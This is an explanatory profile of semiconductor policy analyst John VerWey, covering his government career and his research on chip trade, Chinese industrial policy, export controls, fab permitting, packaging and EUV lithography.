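# John VerWey: career and work on semiconductors, trade and national security

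## Education, government posts and the route to chip policy

John VerWey is an American policy analyst who studies the semiconductor industry, its supply chains and the measures governments use to build up the industry at home or hold it back abroad. He works at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Washington State. He previously worked at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US International Trade Commission (USITC) and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). While at PNNL, he has also written reports on chips for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

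### How companies make a chip

Chips go through design, manufacturing and a final stage of assembly, test and packaging (ATP). *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) describes two ways of organising this work. Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, do all of it themselves, while others specialise. A "fabless" company such as Qualcomm or AMD designs chips but owns no factory. A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC or China's SMIC makes chips to other firms' designs. In the foundry's factory, or fab, semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) builds up the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light, depositing materials and etching parts of them away. An ATP firm such as Amkor or ASE then cuts the chips from the wafer, tests them and encloses them so that they can connect to a device. Specialisation spread because costs rose. By 2019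 a fab could cost $10 billion or more, and only the largest firms could afford the newest process node, the latest generation of chip-making technology. Engineers name nodes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced nodes. A chip may therefore be designed in the United States, manufactured in Taiwan, tested in Malaysia and built into a smartphone in China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, estimated that design and manufacturing each add about 45% of a chip's value and ATP the remaining 10%.

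### Education and first jobs

According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, VerWey has two bachelor's degrees from Gonzaga University, in history and Asian studies, and a master's in international political economy from the London School of Economics. None of these degrees is technical. International political economy covers how governments and markets affect each other across borders, which broadly describes his later work.

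Before entering government, he worked as a program manager at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, and consulted for the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee. His biographies don't give the dates of his degrees or of either job, or the order of the two jobs.

### The order of the government posts

The three government posts also lack dates, and published sources list them in opposite orders. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *John VerWey*, a biography from June 2022, lists USTR first, then the USITC, then BIS, as does the World Affairs Council's *John VerWey*. The notes to an interview with him on the podcast ChinaTalk list BIS first and USTR last.

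The two orders are consistent if the biographies start from the most recent job, as short professional biographies usually do, and the podcast starts from the earliest. The committee biography in the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) supports this reading, since it lists USTR next to PNNL and the other two posts afterwards. VerWey most likely worked at BIS first, then the USITC, then USTR.

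The only firm date for these posts is July 2019, when VerWey published an article from the USITC's Office of Industries, with a commission email address. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) gives one of its own document numbers to his article in the first 2022 issue of *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering society IEEE, so he had moved there by then. If the likely sequence is right, his time at USTR fell between those two points and lasted at most about two and a half years.

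### Commerce: export controls and industry surveys

BIS runs the main US system of export controls, which requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Its officials decide which products need a licence and how readily to grant one, and the second decision can matter as much as the first. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. Certain advanced AI chips already needed a licence for shipment to China and Macau, and they still do, but BIS now considers each application separately, with strict conditions, instead of starting from a presumption that it will refuse.

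The Bureau of Industry and Security also has a research arm, the Office of Technology Evaluation, which assesses whether American industry can support national defense and whether export controls work, according to the mission statement in the bureau's *U.S. Air Force C-17 Aircraft Supply Chain Impact Assessment* (2018). VerWey's title at Commerce was industry analyst, which sounds more like a job in this office than one in licensing. The National Academies say that while in government he co-led a "multiyear assessment of the microelectronics defense industrial base", the companies the military depends on for its chips.

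One study by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closely fits that description. In December 2016 the bureau filed its *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, a plan to survey about 400 companies that design or make chips in the United States or supply the equipment and materials. Another part of Commerce, the International Trade Administration, had asked for the study because it lacked detailed information on what American chip producers could make. The last such survey was in 2009.

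The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the power to make companies answer its questions. Officials expected each firm to spend about 14 hours on a spreadsheet that covered wafer starts (the number of wafers a fab begins to process), packaging, finances, staff, mergers, research spending and cyber incidents. They wanted to find where the supply chain depended on a single supplier and which skills the country was losing. They planned to publish a report in December 2017. BIS now dates the finished assessment to 2019 and offers no public data from it.

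The filing does not name VerWey, so the match rests on subject and timing. If it is right, the survey would have shown him what individual firms could produce and whom they bought from, in responses that BIS had promised to keep confidential. Most outside analysts of the chip industry work instead from trade statistics, company accounts and market research.

### The USITC: what trade does to an industry

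The USITC is an independent federal agency that studies trade for the president, USTR and Congress, and rules on certain complaints about imports. It does not set trade policy. Its analysts typically examine how a tariff, a foreign subsidy or a shift in supply affects American producers and buyers.

VerWey was a semiconductor industry analyst at the USITC. If his time at BIS came earlier, this was the first of his known job titles to mention chips. The commission lets its staff publish research under their own names, and VerWey published his history of Chinese chip policy this way in 2019. The paper carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the USITC or any commissioner, and in it he thanked three anonymous referees for their comments.

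How senior he was is less clear. According to his National Academies biography, he led investigations for the executive branch and congressional committees. His biographies at CSET, PNNL and the National Bureau of Asian Research, a policy research institute where he is also a fellow, describe him as supporting investigations at the USITC and Commerce. Such biographies usually come from their subject, so the agreement among three of them proves little, but "supporting" is the safer description.

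### USTR and the screening of foreign investment

USTR negotiates trade agreements for the president and acts against foreign practices that it judges unfair. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into China's drive to dominate the chip industry, and it concluded that the policy was "unreasonable and discriminatory", as China Economic Review's *US labels Chinese chips as economic threat* reports. The resulting tariff on a wide range of Chinese semiconductors started at 0% and will rise on June 23, 2027, to a rate that USTR will announce 30 days before.

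VerWey worked there as a Director for Investment and a staff liaison to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose annual report for 2020 lists the other members as the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, USTR and the White House science office. A staff liaison handles an agency's share of the committee's work below the level of the political appointees.

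A CFIUS review is narrower than a USITC study because the committee may consider only how a transaction would affect national security. A trade report could cover the loss of jobs or market share to a foreign buyer at length, but CFIUS may consider such losses only to the extent that they affect security.

Congress had expanded the committee's authority shortly before VerWey probably joined USTR. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* traces the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 to worries about Chinese and other foreign investment in American companies with advanced technology, and calls it the most comprehensive revision of the review process since 2007. The Treasury issued final regulations in February 2020. VerWey was probably at USTR, or about to join, when the agencies began to apply them.

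### Where trade met national security

He held these posts during the years when the United States applied a series of trade measures to the chip industry. In July 2018 it put a 25% tariff on semiconductors from China. It then restricted exports along the chip supply chain to constrain Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, contrasts the industry's reluctance about these measures, which it had not requested, with American chip makers' leading role in the trade conflict with Japan in the 1980s.

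Tariffs apply to chips entering the country, export controls to the machines, software and chips leaving it, and investment reviews to the ownership of companies, but all three depend on much the same knowledge. If only two or three firms in the world make a certain machine, for example, a trade economist needs to know that to estimate who would pay for a tariff, and a licensing officer needs to know it to judge whether a ban would work or just send the customer to a competitor. For a CFIUS reviewer, it may determine whether the sale of one of those firms is a danger. VerWey had worked in the agencies that deal with each of these questions.

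The overlap already appears in his 2019 work at the USITC, a trade agency, where he counted export controls and investment restrictions among the factors that could slow China's chip makers. His job titles also moved toward security. The World Affairs Council, where he was a fellow in 2021 and 2022, introduces him as a "nonproliferation analyst" at PNNL. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop the spread of weapons and the means to make them, and export controls are among its oldest tools. By June 2022 he was the laboratory's East Asia National Security Advisor.

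### PNNL and CSET at the same time

VerWey's role at CSET, which published several of his best-documented reports, was a second affiliation alongside his job at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). In June 2022, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, described him as an advisor at PNNL who also served as a consultant to CSET. A year later, PNNL's *John VerWey Appointed to National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine Committee* (2023) described him as a PNNL advisor and a non-resident fellow of both CSET and the National Bureau of Asian Research. A non-resident fellow typically writes for an institution while holding a main job elsewhere.

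VerWey's CSET fellowship seems to have ended since. In June 2026, CSET described the fellowship in the past tense and his post at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the present. PNNL still listed the fellowship in April 2026, so either it ended that spring or, more probably, one of the two institutions was slow to update its page. Both give PNNL as his employer, and there is no sign of a newer post.

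### The move into chips

VerWey has also written about the industry for a general audience in a Substack newsletter, *Semi-Literate*. The ChinaTalk interview introduces him as its author and covers Chinese government investment funds, export controls and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that funds domestic chip manufacturing and research. Another topic is "Fabs not Labs", apparently a reply to *Labs over Fabs*, a report by the podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, and Chris Miller of Tufts University. Schneider (2021) described that report in *ChinaTalk* as a case for spending more broadly than the planned CHIPS legislation did. The interview notes do not connect the two phrases or attribute "Fabs not Labs" to VerWey, so the phrase is weak evidence that he preferred to spend the money on factories.

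The notes and his biographies give the sequence of his jobs, but they also don't explain why a graduate in history and Asian studies took up semiconductors. He may have chosen the subject, or a supervisor at Commerce may have assigned him to a chip survey just as the industry was becoming a government concern.

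## Research at the US International Trade Commission

VerWey's publications show more precisely than his biographies when he worked at the USITC. His earliest known briefing on chips appeared in March 2018, and the last of these papers in November 2019. He published two-page briefings, working papers intended to draw criticism from outside experts, and articles in the commission's *Journal of International Commerce and Economics*. Like his history of Chinese chip policy, they all give their authors' views, not the commission's.

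Cars were a side subject in VerWey's research. *The Automotive Semiconductor Market* (Lawrence and VerWey, 2019) described a growing market in which many American companies held leading positions, and *Building Vehicle Autonomy* (Coffin, Oliver and VerWey, 2019) covered the sensors, chips and software of self-driving vehicles. Most of his other work deals with gaps in trade figures, which record where a product last crossed a border but not where companies created its value or who owns the factory.

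### Deficits with countries that only package chips

*Global Value Chains* (VerWey, 2018) explains why the United States ran growing chip deficits with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam even though American companies had nearly half of the world's chip sales. In his account, these four countries had no chip industry of their own, but they did assembly, testing and packaging. Suppose an American company designs a $100 chip, a Taiwanese foundry makes it and a plant in Malaysia packages it. When the chip reaches the United States, officials record a $100 import from Malaysia, although the Malaysian plant added only about $10. They don't count the design, worth about $45, among American exports of goods.

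The distortion is smaller when the wafer comes from an American fab, because its shipment to Malaysia already counts as an export and offsets most of the later import. VerWey did not separate the two cases. He first wrote that a correction would shrink the deficits or "perhaps" turn them into a surplus, but later wrote that a large surplus was most likely. He lacked the data to settle the question because the best international database grouped chips with radios, medical instruments and watches.

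The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Written Comments to USDOC and USTR Regarding Administration Report* (2017) had already made the same argument, and VerWey listed them among his sources. The industry had good reason to play down its own deficits because the administration was then preparing a report on trade deficits, but the accounting logic is sound.

The export total in VerWey's overview of electronics trade for 2017 can mislead in a similar way. Total US electronics exports rose by $7.9 billion that year because re-exports of foreign goods grew, while exports of goods made in the United States fell slightly.

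His method also did not count chips inside finished products, which are a larger gap. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, from AEI, the think tank where VerWey once worked, estimates that the United States used $156 billion of chips in 2024, produced $68 billion and imported only $40 billion. Most of the remaining $48 billion presumably arrived inside phones, computers and other devices, which customs officials do not count as chips.

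### Where a factory is and who owns it

To address this, VerWey looked at both the country where the factory is located and the country where its owner is headquartered for every flow of chips. For trade, he used the Census Bureau's figures on "related parties", which show how much of an import passes between branches of the same company. For production, he listed China's fabs and marked each as Chinese or foreign by its majority owner.

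In *East Asia-Pacific's Participation in the Global Value Chain for Electronic Products* (2019), Torsekar and VerWey applied the trade method to the years 2005 to 2016. They attributed an average of 55% of American chip imports from China to the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies. The average for Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore and Thailand was 75%. In the first of his two papers on Chinese policy, published in July 2019, VerWey put the Chinese figure at nearly 60% for 2017. On these figures, a tariff on Chinese chips, such as the one the United States imposed in 2018, would fall largely on American companies importing their own products.

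The true share is probably lower because related-party trade also includes purchases by foreign companies' American subsidiaries from their parents, as Torsekar and VerWey explain in a footnote. If Samsung's American branch imports memory chips from Samsung's fab in Xi'an, the purchase could count towards the 60%, even though no American company made the chips.

VerWey's account of the remaining 40% or so is weaker still. He reasoned that these imports probably came from other foreign companies' plants in China, because Chinese companies had less than 5% of world chip sales. But companies with a small share of world sales can have a much larger share of the trade between two countries. He also cited Intel, which knew of no microprocessors from Chinese companies on the American market, but microprocessors are only one kind of chip.

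The production example in the second paper, from August 2019, contains a mistake. VerWey wrote that fabs in China could start about 415,000 wafers of 300 mm diameter a month at the end of 2018, and that 195,000 of these (47%) were in fabs with foreign majority owners. But the current capacities listed in his appendix add up to 550,000 a month, of which 385,000 (70%) were foreign-owned. SK Hynix, Samsung and Intel alone had 340,000, all for memory chips.

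The figure of 195,000 matches the capacity that four foreign foundries planned to reach eventually, including a GlobalFoundries fab that was on hold. VerWey probably added up the wrong column and left out the memory plants. The error weakened his case that chips made in China were often not Chinese chips, since 70% supports it better than 47%.

### The trade in chip-making machines

*What's Causing U.S. Semiconductor Equipment Production and Exports to Grow?* (VerWey, 2019), a briefing from January, examines why the United States appeared to export more SME than it produced. VerWey attributed the gap to second-hand machines. Chip makers closed many older fabs, built for 200 mm wafers, around the recession of 2007 to 2009, and their equipment filled the used market. When demand for older chips later recovered, American manufacturers bought back used machines, refurbished them and sold them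 abroad. These sales counted as exports, but the machines did not count as new production.

This is plausible, but VerWey did not measure it. His only figure for used machines is the $181 million a year that American chip companies spent on them between 2012 and 2016, which is weak evidence about sales to Asia.

The July 2019 working paper *The Health and Competitiveness of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industry* (VerWey, 2019) updated a 2006 USITC study. The ten largest makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) had raised their share of world sales from 58% in 2004 to 69% in 2018, and a single company often led each step of production. The Dutch firm ASML had about 75% of the market for lithography, which projects circuit patterns onto wafers, and the American company Lam Research had about 60% of the market for etching. The three largest American suppliers earned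 over 90% of their SME revenue abroad. China, the country Washington most wanted to slow down, was the industry's fastest-growing customer, and its SME imports had almost tripled in four years, to $30.6 billion.

VerWey also miscalculated the growth of American exports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment, which rose from $14.5 billion in 2014 to $22.3 billion in 2018. He gave the increase as 35%, but it was 54%. He seems to have divided by the 2018 figure instead of the 2014 figure.

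VerWey named artificial intelligence as one of five trends that would shape the industry, and expected it to raise demand for chips and therefore for semiconductor manufacturing equipment. He was right about the direction, but the McKinsey forecast he used was far too low. McKinsey expected total chip sales of $362 billion in 2025, including $65 billion of AI chips. Sales had already reached $627 billion in 2024, according to AEI.

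He also expected Dutch exports to grow as chip makers adopted ASML's newest machines, and they did. The Netherlands had 13% of world SME exports between 2014 and 2018. *Tracing the Import Sources of Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Lotze 2024), a later USITC briefing, reports that the Dutch share had reached 21% by 2023. The American share fell from 23% to 17%, while Singapore's rose from 10% to 18%. VerWey's question about ownership matters here too. American companies such as Applied Materials build machines in Singapore, so the American industry may have lost less ground than the export figures suggest.

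### Six decades of Chinese plans

VerWey's two papers on Chinese chip policy are his most ambitious work at the commission. In the July paper, he divided the policy's history into four periods based on changes in planning, not technology.

From 1956 to 1990 the Chinese state ran the semiconductor industry on the Soviet model. By 1965 China was well ahead of Taiwan and South Korea, but it kept its research laboratories separate from its factories, so new designs rarely reached production. The Cultural Revolution then stopped progress. By 1985 state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, but only one factory met its targets.

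Between 1990 and 2002, the Chinese government put most of its money into a few large firms and paired them with foreign partners. Project 908 took eight years to produce chips that were by then out of date. Under its successor, Project 909, Huahong worked with Japan's NEC and started on time, largely because NEC copied the layout of an existing plant and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. As a result, Huahong's own engineers learned little, and when memory prices fell, the company lost 700 million yuan in one year.

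SMIC dominated the period from 2002 to 2014. Founded by a Taiwanese industry veteran, it combined tax breaks and state loans with foreign partners and engineers recruited from abroad. In 2014 China's government set up a national investment fund, and a year later it published Made in China 2025, a plan for ten manufacturing sectors. By 2017 the national fund had secured about $21 billion, and provincial and city funds more than $80 billion. VerWey judged these plans the best designed and best funded so far.

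### What Japan, Taiwan and South Korea did differently

In August VerWey asked why three of China's neighbours had built successful chip industries when China had not. Japanese companies licensed American technology while their government kept American investors out. The companies then concentrated on DRAM, the working memory of computers, and their share of that market rose from under 30% in 1978 to nearly 75% in 1986. Banks with close ties to the chip makers kept lending to them through downturns.

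Taiwan founded a public research institute in 1973 and spun companies out of it. About 19,000 technicians trained in the United States returned between 1980 and 1988. In 1987 Morris Chang, formerly of Texas Instruments, founded TSMC, which pioneered the foundry model. In South Korea, rival conglomerates kept investing in DRAM through the 1985 recession. They gained again when Japanese companies cut production under a trade agreement with the United States.

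All three concentrated on one part of the market and had enough skilled people to absorb foreign technology. VerWey argued that China lacked both the focus and the people. Local governments duplicated each other's projects, and foreign companies collected more than half of one tax break meant to build up the domestic industry. By one estimate, the industry needed 700,000 workers by 2020 and had 300,000. Chinese companies had hired more than 1,300 senior engineers from Taiwan since 2014, offering 50% raises and free trips home, but this filled little of the gap.

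The two problems are connected because engineers learn to make advanced chips mainly by making slightly less advanced ones, so a country that buys a fab without training its own staff has to buy the next one too. VerWey acknowledged that the comparison is limited because none of the three neighbours had faced American export controls.

### Export controls without allies

VerWey doubted that American controls on SME had achieved much. The July working paper drew heavily on letters from companies to the Commerce Department, which was considering new controls on emerging technologies. American suppliers had about half of the world market, so a Chinese fab that could not buy from one of them could often turn to a Japanese or European competitor. Lam Research wrote that foreign alternatives existed for all of its technologies. Commerce had dropped its controls on one type of etching machine in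 2016 because similar machines were widely available, particularly in China. The companies added that lost sales would leave them less money for research. After the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China built the world's fastest computer with its own processors.

These companies wanted to keep selling to China, so their letters alone are weak evidence. The GAO, Congress's audit office, had no such interest and reached a similar view in 2002. It found that the United States was the only member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control group, that considered China's purchases of SME a concern.

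In August VerWey gave two reasons why earlier controls had done little: the machines Chinese companies wanted were often too old to need a licence, and other countries sold many of the ones that did need one. Project 909 is an example of the second. Huahong passed over IBM and another American bidder because it feared they would not be allowed to export the equipment. It chose NEC instead, and China got the fab.

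VerWey wrote that export controls imposed jointly with other countries "could be particularly damaging", since China could not make the most important machines and bought them from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. The paper is slightly unclear about how much controls had already slowed China. Its conclusion lists other countries' export controls among the things that had held China back, but earlier in the paper VerWey thought American controls might have slowed it only marginally.

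### Did he expect China to catch up?

In the abstract of the August paper, VerWey writes that China's plans "will not achieve their desired success" because of a shortage of skilled people and strong foreign competition. But in the conclusion, he writes that China has the planning, motivation and funding to ensure that it "eventually catches up".

Both can be true if the abstract refers to the official timetable, under which China would be one or two generations behind by 2020 and level with the leaders in the main segments by 2030. But VerWey gave no date for "eventually", so almost no outcome could prove the conclusion wrong. He was firmer in the July paper, predicting that the current plans would not produce an industry able to make advanced chips in large enough volumes to compete with the leading foreign companies.

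He was also inconsistent about how far behind China was. A table in the August paper puts Chinese technology at 28 nm in 2018, one to two years behind the leaders. In the text, VerWey writes that TSMC introduced 28 nm chips in 2011 and was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018, and that SMIC's new fabs would be five to six years behind. The table cannot be right given TSMC's dates, so five to six years is the better estimate. VerWey credits the table to a 2016 book, which could not have covered 2018. He may also have confused years with generations, since elsewhere he puts China one to two generations behind.

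VerWey put SMIC's output at a tenth of TSMC's, comparing 95,000 wafer starts per month with more than a million. This leaves out SMIC's 229,000 smaller wafers, which have about the same total area as the 95,000 larger ones. He also expected Chinese-owned fabs to reach about 1.15 million wafer starts at full capacity, compared with 1.5 million at new TSMC and Samsung fabs, but the Chinese projects in his tables add up to more than 1.4 million. By that total, China's planned capacity nearly matched what the two leaders were adding, and the gap was mainly in technology.

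### The forecast since 2019

Much of that planned capacity never appeared. Two fabs belonging to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed investor, made up 500,000 of the 1.1 million wafer starts planned for memory. The company defaulted on its debts in 2020 and went into court-supervised restructuring the next year, before either plant had produced chips. This closely fits VerWey's diagnosis that money was badly allocated.

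SMIC's record also supports him on advanced chips, because in more than six years it had not closed its gap of five to six years with TSMC. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, five years after TSMC reached that node. In late 2025 TechInsights examined SMIC's newest process and found it still less dense than the 5 nm processes TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020. TSMC was by then starting mass production at 2 nm. SMIC's revenue for 2025 was about $9.3 billion, and TSMC's was about $122 billion.

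SMIC has done much better in older chips than the forecast suggested. Its capacity passed the equivalent of one million 200 mm wafers a month in 2025, more than double the 2017 level. VerWey saw such production mainly as a sign of how far behind China was, whereas USTR treated it as a threat in its December 2024 investigation.

The forecast has been least accurate for memory chips. When he wrote, no Chinese-owned company was selling them in volume. YMTC, which makes storage chips, had a 232-layer chip on the market in 2022, the same year as its leading rivals. CXMT, which he listed under its earlier name, Innotron, was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker in the second quarter of 2025, according to its listing prospectus, though with only about 4% of sales. CXMT's business is viable and YMTC's chips were advanced, so a shortage of engineers was not decisive in memory.

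Export controls make the result at SMIC harder to interpret. In 2019 VerWey reported that SMIC had bought an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which chip makers use for the finest patterns. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to export the machine lapse that year, and it was never delivered. The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own in 2023. SMIC had to make its 7 nm chips with older lithography machines, which need more steps and waste more wafers.

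Events have supported VerWey's view that export controls would hurt China more if allies joined in, but the allied rules left gaps. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly older machines that the rules still allowed. Because the rules kept SMIC from buying the best machines, it is impossible to say whether it would have lagged anyway for the reasons he gave, a lack of skilled people and strong competitors.

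## Reports for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

After studying why China's chip subsidies had achieved so little while he was at the USITC, VerWey turned at CSET to how the United States should spend its own. CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and studies how new technologies (mainly AI, advanced computing and biotechnology) affect security. VerWey first wrote three reports on rebuilding American chip manufacturing, then moved on to how governments can recognise and assess new technologies. His CSET page also lists the Supply Chain Explorer, an online guide to advanced chip production for non-experts, but does not describe his contribution.

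### How long it takes to build a fab

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) came out in October 2021, while Congress was working on the CHIPS Act. VerWey argued that subsidies would achieve less if American regulations made fabs slow to build. He studied about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

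Japan built fabs fastest, in an average of 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736), where most fabs are in the United States, and Southeast Asia (781). The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Over the same period, the number of new fabs in China rose from 14 to 95. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

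Laurie Locascio gave lower counts at a forum recorded in the National Academies' *Reimagining Supply Chains for National Resiliency* (2025). She cited 122 major fabs worldwide between 2010 and 2020, including 17 in the United States. VerWey counts more than 122 in the United States, China and Taiwan alone, so the two lists must use different definitions, but both show few American projects.

The link to permits is the weak point of VerWey's argument. He started counting when construction began, and companies need several of the permits he discussed before then. His figures therefore leave out much of the delay that permits cause, and the 253-day increase in American construction times may have other explanations, such as a shortage of workers or a company's decision to wait for demand. The recent American sample is also small, at 22 fabs, so a single project that stalled and took nine years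 would add more than 100 days to the average.

TSMC's later experience fits the ranking. City Journal's *A Culture of Safetyism Chains the CHIPS Act* contrasts the company's first Arizona fab, where production was delayed from 2024 to 2025, with its Japanese fab, which was ahead of schedule. This comparison also does not separate the effect of permits from that of other factors.

VerWey also listed what a fab needs from its site, including up to five million gallons of water a day and land with little seismic activity. Low seismic activity is not an absolute requirement, since Japan and Taiwan have frequent earthquakes and were among the three fastest builders. WIRED later cited one of his reports on the industry's demand for water, according to CSET's *Supply Chains*.

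### Permits and the 2024 exemption

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. VerWey warned that a CHIPS subsidy might count as a major action. Environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, more than twice the time it takes to build a fab. But a delay that long was close to a worst case. *Implementing CHIPS*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that an agency can first write a shorter assessment and needs the full statement only if it expects significant effects.

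His own proposals dealt more with air pollution permits, which could take 12 to 18 months for large projects. He wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to create a fast track for fabs, and gave the example of an Intel plant in Oregon. Intel's flexible permit let it make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without separate approvals, as long as total emissions stayed within an agreed limit. VerWey also wanted Washington to remove federal rules that duplicated state ones and to invest in utilities and transport. For raw materials, he preferred cooperating with allies, because a new mining project takes at least ten years.

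In October 2024 President Biden signed a law that exempted CHIPS-funded fab projects from NEPA review (MacGillivray, *When Green and Growth Compete*). The law came three years after VerWey's report, and there is no evidence that the report influenced it. Fabs on federal land can still need a review, which took more than a year in one case (Trinity Consultants, *Permitting the Future*).

The exemption probably did not remove the biggest obstacle. American Affairs cites a report on barriers to manufacturing that ranks a Clean Water Act provision first, two Clean Air Act provisions second and third, and NEPA outside the top ten. This supports VerWey's proposal on air permits more than his warning about 4.5-year reviews.

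Environmental critics worry about pollution from PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, and about the strain fabs put on local resources. VerWey accepted that permits prevent harm that companies have little financial reason to avoid. His fast track would have kept a limit on total emissions, and he did not ask for a blanket exemption, so the objection applies more to the 2024 law than to his proposals.

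### Packaging and materials

VerWey's next report, *Re-Shoring Advanced Semiconductor Packaging* (June 2022), dealt with assembly, testing and packaging (ATP), the last stage of production. Companies had moved ATP to Asia because it needed many workers and added little value. VerWey argued that advanced packaging was different because, as circuits become harder to shrink, engineers gain more performance from the way they connect several chips inside one package. He recommended that the government favour fab proposals that include a packaging plant on the same site, and fund research on automation and on chiplets, small chips that work together as one.

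After the CHIPS Act passed in August 2022, he used a report, which PNNL also issued, to extend the argument to materials. He published a shorter version, *Betting the House*, in his newsletter, Semi-Literate. There he wrote that a fab in Arizona, for example, does not make the American supply chain meaningfully more resilient if it uses materials from competitor countries and sends its chips to Asia for packaging.

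The United States had about 3% of the world's capacity for assembling, testing and packaging chips, and Asia had 81%. American companies that make their own chips ran 48 of their 59 packaging plants abroad. None of the 20 largest makers of substrates, the layers that connect a chip to a circuit board, was American. The country also had no supplier of sulfuric acid pure enough for advanced chips.

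VerWey wanted the government to use the act's flexibility to support substrates and circuit boards for AI and other high-performance chips. He argued that companies taking subsidies for fabs should bring commitments from their suppliers to produce more in the United States. He suggested Mexico or allied countries for production that made no economic sense in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) similarly argued for dividing the $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies between fabs and ATP.

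VerWey was right about the gaps but overstated his conclusion. Packaging plants cost far less than fabs, and American companies already have them in several countries. A fab in Arizona therefore reduces dependence on Taiwan for the hardest step, even if its wafers then go to Malaysia. His argument is stronger for specialised inputs such as Ajinomoto build-up film, which is used in AI chip packages and comes almost entirely from Asia.

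His cost estimate is also rough. He expected each new American packaging plant to cost between $750 million and $1.5 billion, assuming costs at least double those in China. The Chinese plants he listed were valued at $200 million to about $850 million in company accounts. Doubling those figures gives $400 million to $1.7 billion, so it is unclear where his narrower range came from.

### What the CHIPS Act did for suppliers

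The act did authorise at least $2.5 billion for a national advanced packaging program in 2022 alone, according to CSIS's *Advanced Packaging and the Future of Moore's Law*.

Materials did worse than fabs under the CHIPS Act. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim, who worked on the subsidies, explains that materials plants did not qualify for the act's 25% tax credit. The government could add 5% to 15% of a fab's cost on top of the credit, but it would have had to pay about 40% of the cost of a materials plant. Officials hoped that suppliers would follow the big fabs, but Taiwanese companies told Kim to come back when there was a third fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan.

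This supports VerWey's view that fabs alone would not bring enough suppliers. But he expected too much from the act's flexibility, because officials could not extend the tax credit themselves.

ASIC (2023), a semiconductor industry coalition, described the same problem in packaging. Packaging companies would not move without their suppliers, who were waiting to see more packaging companies before moving themselves. Operating costs also seemed higher than in Asia, and workers would be hard to find. VerWey had acknowledged the costs and the shortage of skills. He proposed subsidising packaging companies and suppliers at the same time and concentrating on advanced products. This could solve the coordination problem, but it would not make an American plant cheaper to run once the subsidy ended.

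### Who paid for extreme ultraviolet lithography

In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), VerWey asked how a technology that American government laboratories pioneered became the monopoly of a Dutch company, ASML. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine fires lasers at 50,000 drops of tin a second to produce light with a very short wavelength. Mirrors direct the light through a vacuum onto the wafer. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs nine printing steps with EUV, or 34 with the older machines that SMIC has had to use.

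Researchers began investigating the idea behind EUV lithography in 1981, and the first devices with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. In 1986 the Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented early results to a sceptical audience. The same year, reviewers rejected a proposal from AT&T Bell Laboratories, saying nobody would ever need such small features on silicon chips.

Governments and companies took turns funding EUV research. Intel approved $200 million in 1992, and the Department of Energy funded a national program from 1994. When the department stopped its funding, Intel led a consortium that committed $250 million to the department's laboratories in 1997 and covered all of their EUV research costs. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent an estimated $1 billion over 14 years on a broader lithography program. Japan and the European Commission supported their own projects. In 2012,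 when ASML was short of cash, Intel committed $4 billion to the company in exchange for shares and further development, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each.

Intel gained little from its early support for EUV. It pushed for ASML to join the American consortium and supported ASML's purchase of the last American maker of lithography machines, but it then fell behind in manufacturing and started using EUV in volume only in 2023, after Samsung and TSMC.

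### Can governments spot the next one?

VerWey concluded that governments can do most to promote a technology early, when they have little idea whether it needs protection. Restrictions at that stage might have slowed EUV research and hurt Intel. By the time EUV's importance was obvious, companies had built an international supply chain, and ASML made only about 15% of each machine itself.

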